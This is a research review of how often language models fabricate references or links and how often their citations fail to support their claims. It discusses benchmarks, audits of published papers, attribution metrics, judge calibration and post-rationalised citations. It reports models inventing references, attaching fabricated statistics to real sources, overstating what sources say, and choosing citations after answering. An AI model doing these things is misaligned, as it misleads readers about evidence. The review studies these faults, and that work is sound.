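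Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 14.9%, both explaining that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Every other model declined less than 3% of the time. Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all responses, but it gave a reference in only 47.9% of them, so 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time. A reader who already has a reference from each model therefore has more reason to trust Sonnet's, even though Opus 4.8 fabricated fewer references overall. The study cannot show how many references would have been wrong if the models had not declined.

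Naser tested ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. They produced 69,557 references, and the share that failed his test ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). The models were also instructed not to cite any papers in 3,030 control answers, and those answers contained no citations. Naser concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, but this control doesn't show what they do without either instruction.

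He then trained a classifier to spot bad references from their text alone. It uses 27 features, such as the number of authors, title length and year. Rejected references had fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07) and rarely included "et al." (5% against 22%). The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.876, where 0.5 is chance. On models left out of training, the average AUROC fell to 0.834, and the score for Kimi K2.5 was only 0.672.

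That is good enough to decide which references to check first, but not to decide which ones exist. The classifier was also trained on labels from Naser's matching score, which depends partly on the authors. Some of the references it flags may therefore be real papers with garbled author lists.

Naser also found that a reference was more likely to be real if the model repeated it. References that a model produced in only one of three attempts at the same prompt matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it produced at least twice.

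Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references they collected were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Turning on web search, along with a prompt to reason step by step, made no consistent difference.

### Why the ranges differ so much

| Study | Request | When a reference counts as fabricated | Range across models |
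|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | A literature review on a general topic | A manual search finds no work with a similar title and authors | 18% to 55% |
| Topaz and colleagues | One missing reference in a biomedical passage | The title matches nothing in four databases | 10.2% to 98.4% |
| Naser | Important papers on a topic | The combined score for title, authors and year is below 80 | 11.4% to 56.8% |
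| Xu and colleagues | 10 to 30 references in a field of computer science | The title's best match has a similarity of 0.9 or less | 14.2% to 94.9% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of models, since very small ones had the highest rates in Topaz and colleagues' study. But the same model can also get quite different results in different studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 14.2% in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9% in Naser's. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was instead lower in Naser's test, at 33.5% compared with 45.8%, so no single correction factor would reconcile the two studies.

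Naser's range is wide largely because his test was strict. When he lowered the passing score from 80 to 65, the range shrank to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's figure fell from 45.3% to 16.7%. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of works that do not exist, because an automated web search found that 71 of 75 references with scores from 65 to 79 were real. Tong and colleagues also found real works among 423 references that an earlier dataset had labelled as fake. They could match 252 of them to a single real work each, and in 185 of those the only error was in the authors.

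How often a model cites sources that don't exist also depends on the request. Niimi's results for GPT-4.1 suggest that models do better on famous papers, and a request for recent work takes them away from those papers. In Xu and colleagues' data, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The rate also varied by field, from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. In psychiatry, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o on three disorders. According to Naser's summary, the model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on the two less familiar ones.

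Naser found that all ten models failed his test more often when he asked for recent papers (74.1% overall) than when he asked for foundational ones (55.0%). Both rates are far above the 41.7% for his whole collection, probably because the collection includes answers in which models chose papers from a list he supplied and had little need to invent any. His headline range therefore probably understates how often these models fail his test when they work from memory.

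These differences can be large enough to reverse a comparison. GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9% in Xu and colleagues' test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had 11.4% in Naser's. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default public version of ChatGPT fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) when answering prompts based on orthopaedic guidelines. To estimate the probability that a particular reference exists, a reader needs a rate for the same model, on a similar subject, under a similar test.

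### Links from systems that search

A system that searches the web usually cites pages by their addresses, which a program can check by requesting each page. A failed request may mean that the model invented the address, but real pages also often disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore look up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classify the link as stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it has none.

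They applied this test to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that had answered 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly and writes long reports, had the highest rate of both and gave about 113 links per question.

Separating stale links from invented ones changes how the systems compare. OpenAI's deep research agent had more failed links than GPT-4.1 (10.1% against 5.4%) but fewer hallucinated ones (3.5% against 5.4%). About two thirds of the agent's failed links had once worked, which suggests that it found them through an outdated search index. None of GPT-4.1's failed links had an archived copy. A fresher index would help the agent, whereas GPT-4.1 would need to stop writing addresses that its search had not returned. However, GPT-4.1's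 figures are based on only 336 links.

The test can err in both directions. A server may refuse requests from automated programs, which makes a working page look dead. Rao and colleagues left out links that returned the usual refusal code, and 99.7% of the sample of these links they opened in a real browser led to working sites. Some sites return a normal page for any address, so an invented link can look live. The archive is also incomplete, so a real page that it never saved will look invented once the page disappears. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this last error makes them too high. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same method and treats links without an archived copy as only likely to be invented.

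A second set of 168,021 links came from three newer models answering questions in 32 fields. Of these, 8.2% failed, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Rao and colleagues took these links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. Such records, like OpenAI's list of consulted pages, can include pages that the answer never cites, so these failures are weaker evidence that the models invented links than the failures in the first set.

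Rao and colleagues also turned their test into a small program called urlhealth, which a model can use while it writes. The program sorts links into four groups:

1. Live: the server returns the page.
2. Dead: the server reports that the page does not exist, but the archive has a copy.
3. Likely hallucinated: the server reports that the page does not exist, and the archive has no copy.
4. Unknown: the server gives any other response, or none.

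In an experiment with 435 questions, three models checked their own links with urlhealth and could replace the bad ones. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The improvement is real, but the "under 1%" figure does not count unknown links as failures, and these made up between 10% and 20% of the links. Most of them probably work, since a browser check of 600 unknown links found only 11% dead. A separate breakdown of all the links that GPT-5.1 proposed lists 1.8% as likely hallucinated, presumably because it includes links that the model later dropped. The warnings also help only if the model acts on them. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were bad. The experiment measured only whether the links worked,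 so a model could pass by replacing an invented page with a real one unrelated to the claim.

Some designs prevent made-up references instead of correcting them. Tay describes how academic search tools can label each paper they retrieve and have the model cite only the labels. Ordinary code then rejects any label not on the list. The model never has to write a reference from memory, as with the pointers in Anthropic's Citations feature. A cited paper may still not exist, because the index may contain errors or fake records.

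Models with a search tool can still invent citations if they rarely use it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests 33 models on Thai law and checks every statute section they cite against a collection of Thai statutes. It excludes citations when the collection can't show whether the section exists, so a real law missing from the collection is never counted as invented. With search available, all 13 proprietary models invented sections at or near 0% of the time, but several smaller open models that rarely or never searched invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited. The best models almost never invented sections even from memory, perhaps because statutes are numbered regularly and article titles are not.

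Search is less effective at getting the details right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. Although web search was on, only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones. The models seem to have still relied on memory. When a program fetched the official record and the models revised their references against it, 78.3% were entirely correct.

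### Invented references in published papers

Several groups have looked for fabricated references in published papers. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references had always failed to match database records because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, and their share was stable until late 2022. The researchers attributed any later rise above that share to language models, without trying to decide which individual references were fake.

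By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year and that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. They call the figure conservative because their test ignores wrong authors, years and journals if the title is real.

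In an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz's team checked individual references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, then searched four databases for any title that did not match. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and for early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277.

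The two audits' estimates for the same archive differ widely. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since the *Lancet* audit covered only references with an identifier that it could look up, and an invented paper often has none. Its count also depends on an automated system with a precision of 91%. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the report lacked considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

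Both estimates are far below the rates in tests of models, where even the best models often fabricate more than 10%. The difference is mostly due to people. A fabricated reference reaches print only if an author takes it from a model, fails to notice the problem, and then gets it past moderators, reviewers and editors. As a rough approximation,

published rate = share of references taken from models × fabrication rate × share that authors miss × share that journals miss

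Suppose that 5% of references come from a model's memory, that the model fabricates 40% of those, and that authors miss a quarter of the fabrications and journals miss 85% of the rest that reach them. Then about 0.4% of published references are fabricated (0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.85). The first three numbers are invented, but the last is close to what Zhao and colleagues found when they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

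The published rate of fabricated references can rise even as models improve. If models halved their fabrication rate while authors took four times as many references from them, the published rate would double. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in fields and papers whose writing showed stronger signs of AI use. The references were spread thinly over many papers, which is consistent with authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

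Not all invalid references come from models. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in an average of 0.89% of AI and security papers from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT, and in 1.61% of those from 2025. Topaz's team notes that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed to the increase they found.

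Changes in the rules for authors can also affect the published rate. According to Tay, arXiv now bans authors for a year if there is clear evidence, such as hallucinated references, that they did not check text from a language model. If the threat makes authors check more carefully, the published rate will fall even if models fabricate references as often as before.

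## Whether the source says what is claimed

A matching title or working link shows that a source exists. To check whether it supports the claim, someone has to read it with a definition of support in mind. Researchers use several definitions, so the same answer can pass under one and fail under another.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the standard that much later work builds on. Let s be a statement made at a given time, and let P be the parts of a document collection that the system points to. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

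The statement has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, so the hearer first has to work out what it means from the conversation, for example that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. When the statement is made also matters, because a page that says Harrison died in November 2001 supports "Harrison died over 15 years ago" in 2021 but not in 2010.

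P can have several parts, and the hearer may reason from them. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, P gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The hearer has to add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because background knowledge varies from person to person.

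AIS does not measure whether the statement is true. According to Germain's web page, he is the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, so a chatbot that repeats this and cites the page passes the test. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures.

### Scoring a whole answer

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into two automatic scores for a benchmark called ALCE. They split each answer into sentences, which cite short passages. A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to decide whether one text entails another, then compares each sentence with the passages it cites.

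- Citation recall belongs to a sentence. It is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
- Citation precision belongs to a citation. It is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone and the other cited passages entail the sentence without it.

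An example answer has three sentences and four citations to invented passages. Passage A reports that Harrison's debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. Passage B gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943. Passage C describes the album as one of the first solo albums by a Beatle.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
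| Harrison was 25 when the album came out. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by any Beatle. | C | 0 | C: 0 |

Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 3/4, or 0.75. A and B support the second sentence only when taken together, so both count. C fails because "among the first" is weaker than "the first", regardless of whether the claim about the Beatles album is true.

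An evaluator who checked each citation separately would get a much lower score of 0.25. A and B would both fail on the second sentence, and only one of the four pairs would pass.

ALCE's precision rule is also flawed, because it can penalise a citation that supports part of a sentence. If passage B also gave the album's release date, B alone would support the second sentence. A would then count as irrelevant and precision would fall to 2/4, even though A still confirms part of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their NLI model cannot detect partial support, though their human annotators did credit it. The automatic scores agreed with the annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments.

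A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, citation recall and precision both reached 98.7%, but the share of expected short answers it contained fell from 40.4% to 18.9%. On questions from a Reddit forum, ChatGPT covered more of the expected points when it answered from memory and software attached passages afterwards than when it read passages first (18.6% compared with 12.0%), but its citation recall was lower (15.5% compared with 51.1%).

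### Partial support and overstatement

Passage C is about the right album and nearly supports the sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, study claims like this one, which are stronger than their sources. They distinguish five ways a claim can go too far:

- Relation: the source reports an association and the claim asserts a cause.
- Modality: the source reports that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the claim drops the "may have".
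- Scope: a trial in children with one type of prolonged seizure becomes evidence about patients generally.
- Time: a dated figure or a prediction becomes a current fact.
- Number: a source puts Ebola's reproduction number at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the claim makes it 2.0.

One study tested whether language models notice when a claim goes beyond its source, using 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within what the passage warrants and the other goes slightly beyond it. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how well the passage supported each claim. When asked an ordinary question about support, the models failed to score the warranted claim higher in 47.2% of cases. When the prompt asked whether the wording was too strong for the evidence, the failure rate fell to 24.5%.

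Ties count as failures, and the ordinary prompt offered only a few grades, so some of the 47.2% comes from the coarse scale. A tie is still a practical problem, because identical grades don't help a user decide which wording to keep. The pairs are also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often judges go wrong on typical answers.

Evaluators also disagree about how to treat an overstated claim. In a typical example from *SemanticCite* (2025), the claim is that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in heart disease risk, but the source has "up to 50% in some studies". *InsightRAG* (2026) instructs its judge to class an overstatement as partial support, which the published score counts as support. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators could mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it, so the exercise claim would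 fail.

Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 citations fully support their claims, 30 partly support them and 20 do not support them at all. The support rate is 50% under the strict rule and 80% under the loose one. If the model gives a source confidence of 65%, that is 15 points too high under the strict rule and 15 points too low under the loose one. Any question about source confidence therefore has to specify the rule.

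### Fourteen models as research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models by having them write reports as deep research agents. Their software extracted each pair of a claim and a citation from the reports, fetched the page and ran three checks:

1. Does the link work?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the claim?
3. Does the page support the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

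A language model judged the second and third checks. A claim passed the third if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and failed if the page contradicted it, did not contain it, or left it uncertain.

| Model | Questions answered with valid citations | Links that work | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
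| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
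| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicked a link and glanced at the page would nearly always be reassured, even though the page would support the claim only about 54% of the time with the median model.

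Newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The study appeared in May 2026, so it does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

Some of the figures rest on little data. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but the success rates in the table are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30. If so, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

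They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that as models read more, they become overloaded with information and match facts to sources less accurately.

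The scoring method may account for part of the decline. It checks every citation separately, so a sentence that combines facts from three pages can fail three times even if the pages together fully support it. An agent that has read more pages probably writes more such sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not be intended to cover. Giving the judge all of a sentence's sources at once would show how much of the decline is real.

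The judge may also have missed facts that were on the page. For the relevance check, the software cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, which is usually enough to identify a topic. The paper doesn't specify whether the same cut applied to the check of facts. If it did, the judge would have marked anything past the first 5,000 characters as absent.

Counting absent facts as failures is correct for measuring support, since a page can't support a claim it doesn't contain. However, Onweller and colleagues call the result "factual accuracy", which suggests that the failed claims are false. Many may be true but cited to the wrong page. The score also doesn't distinguish pages that omit a claim from pages that contradict it.

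The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be 11 out of 14 citations, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's overall decline to 17% is too large for a small sample to explain, but the size of its first drop is uncertain.

### Which step loses the support

A research agent is often several models working in sequence. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences back through three such open-source systems. They judged each sentence against all of its citations together, which avoids the problem with combined sources.

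The method compares what each agent wrote with what that agent had received. It first looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If there are none, or they support only part of it, the agent has hallucinated. If they fully support it, the method checks the citations for three other errors: the agent relied on input that had no citation, left out the citation, or gave only some of the necessary citations. If the agent made no error, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the passage and repeats the test.

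| System | Sentences their citations support | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the unsupported sentences from AI-Q and MS-Agent were based on evidence that the system had found but not cited correctly. For example, one AI-Q sentence reported that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release supports the $1 billion, but the percentage came from two other documents that the agent had read and not cited. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal labels of its notes, which a reader cannot open.

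TrajectoryKit's orchestrator instead often attached a precise, fabricated statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, at every step, while the other two systems use stronger models for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the type of error depends more on the model's ability than on the system's design, though they did not test this by swapping models.

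The orchestrators' large share of errors is partly due to the direction of the search. The method starts from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled the same sentence, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. When tested separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Copying extracts from a single page was the safest step, with an error rate of 3.8% for AI-Q.

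Hirsch and colleagues used these results to change AI-Q in two ways. One version gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each version raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% on a larger set of 50 questions. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the true improvement could be much smaller than about five points.

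The tracing also depends on a judge, GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. The individual percentages are therefore rough, especially for the other two systems.

### How reliable the judges are

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early broad test of such judges, combined seven collections of claims and evidence that people had already labelled, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two classes and would be about 50% for random guessing. GPT-3.5 scored about 80% after extra training on the task. GPT-4 without extra training scored between 59% and 83%, depending on the collection.

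Li and colleagues read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66%, GPT-3.5 had missed or misread a detail. For example, it accepted a source about a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for a claim that he became a traitor. In another 26.8%, it had seen only an extract from a web page, while the human annotators could read the whole page, so some of these "errors" were reasonable given the extract. Stricter instructions barely improved the overall results and mostly replaced wrongly accepted claims with wrongly rejected ones.

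Newer judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a DeepSeek model graded 70 medical claims against quotations from their sources. The annotators agreed with each other on 91.4% of the claims, and the model agreed with one of them on 91.4% and with the other on 88.6%. Every time the model disagreed with an annotator, it gave the lower grade.

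Other judges tend to be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers and a model agreed on only 69% of claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. The material was harder because it came from long research reports, and some claims were difficult to interpret. GPT-5 mini, the judge in Hirsch and colleagues' study, can be too strict. In *Peerify* (2026), it failed to confirm a figure of 44.91% that was in the paper it was checking.

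A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the person it is compared with. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators, who had labelled different samples. The judges agreed with the first annotator 90% to 95% of the time and with the second 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, judging them overstated or otherwise unsupported.

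Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that yes-or-no entailment is the wrong test of a citation, even if the judge applies it perfectly. It ignores the sources that the model could have cited but didn't. A science fiction script may entail a sentence about inertia, but it's a poor citation if the search also returned a physics book. A partly supportive citation gets the lowest precision score, even when no better source is available and it would still help a reader. The test also penalises sentences that need no citation, such as a restatement of the question or a sum worked out from earlier sentences.

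CiteEval had people rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account missing evidence, redundancy and credibility. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with an entailment score like ALCE's recall and at 0.73 with CiteEval's own metric, which uses GPT-4o. Part of that advantage comes from the stronger model, because another recall score based on GPT-4o reached 0.61. CiteEval's metric also follows the same guidelines as the human raters, so we should expect it to match their ratings more closely.

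The CiteEval criteria are better for helping readers, but they combine too much to measure source confidence, since a source's credibility is separate from whether it supports the claim. A probability also needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't. An evaluator could score partial support as 0.5, but the model's best answer would then be the expected degree of support rather than the probability of full support.

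### How judge errors distort calibration

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes affect a measured rate. Let θ be the true share of citations that support their claims. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of supporting citations it accepts, and q₀ its specificity, the share of unsupporting ones it rejects. On average, the judge will accept

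accepted share = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The two kinds of error cancel out at only one value of θ, which is 75% when q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. The judge's figure is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it.

A weak judge can hide most of the difference between systems. On the hardest collection in *AttributionBench*, GPT-4 accepted 72% of supported claims and rejected only 47% of unsupported ones. If one system's citations were right 20% of the time and another's 80%, this judge would score them at about 57% and 68%.

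The formula can be reversed to correct a measured rate:

θ = (accepted share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand but did not publish its sensitivity or specificity. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 30% if the judge had q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and about 54% if it was stricter, with q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.9. Both pairs of values are hypothetical, but neither is unusual among the studies above. Comparisons between models are safer if the judge has the same error rates for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this without evidence, and notes that even a small difference in bias can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

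The same errors distort calibration. Suppose a model gives its citations a source confidence of 90%, 60% or 20%, equally often, and is exactly right about each group. The lenient judge, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, would report the following:

| Source confidence | Citations that support the claim | Citations the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 66% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |

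The model's true ECE is 0, but the ECE computed from the judge's verdicts is 0.11. Its AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.70 because the judge marks some good citations as bad and some bad ones as good. A model that gave confidences of 84%, 66% and 42% would look perfectly calibrated to this judge, even though all three numbers would be wrong.

An evaluator can estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample that people have labelled, then correct each row with the reversed formula. The sample has to be fairly large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled items to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

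The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate at every level of confidence, which may not be true if the judge and the model make similar mistakes. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) raised this concern about its own results, because GPT-4 was judging answers from a search engine that also ran on GPT-4. Overstated claims could cause the same problem. A model may be very confident in a source that is too weak for the claim because the source is on topic, and a judge may accept it for the same reason.

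If only 70% of the citations in the top row supported their claims, and the judge's specificity there were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the judge would again accept 84% of the citations (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7). Its figures would be the same for a well-calibrated model and for one that is 20 points overconfident. To tell the two models apart, people would have to label a separate sample of citations at each level of confidence.

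## Whether the claim came from the source named

A model that is given a page and asked for the capital of Germany can take "Berlin" from the page, or answer from memory and then cite the page because it contains the same answer. The two responses look the same, and both pass any test of whether the page supports the answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this example to define a stricter standard. They call a citation "faithful" if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Faithfulness to retrieved text, by contrast, only requires the content to match. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, they call the result post-rationalisation. The resulting citation can be good, like the page that names the capital,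 or bad, like a page about Berlin's nightlife cited because it contains the word "Berlin".

Researchers test for post-rationalisation by changing the documents and asking the model again. They can add words to a page the model did not cite and see whether the model then cites it, or change the fact in the pages and see whether the answer changes.

### Moving the citation

Wallat and colleagues tried the first method on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and repeated the question. The phrase appeared again in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of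 the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's headline figure, that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, is the rate at which a deliberate trap using planted phrases succeeded in one model. Ordinary answers contain no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't measure how often their citations are post-rationalised.

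The experiment also lacked a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by removing the planted words and counting how often the model still cited the document. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

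When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had received but not cited, the model then cited that passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero. This control mattered most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without planting and 79% to 90% of the time after it. It cited them for the sentence in question only 11% to 20% of the time. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% is not explained by counting citations elsewhere in the answer.

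Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage does contain the words of the claim. The experiment also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Qwen could have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and then chosen the citation by matching words.

The test does show that a model can choose its citation separately from its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), Van Dort and Heuss studied this process inside a model with 8 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues report that Van Dort and Heuss found that simple heuristics produced the citations in parallel with the answer.

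### Changing the fact

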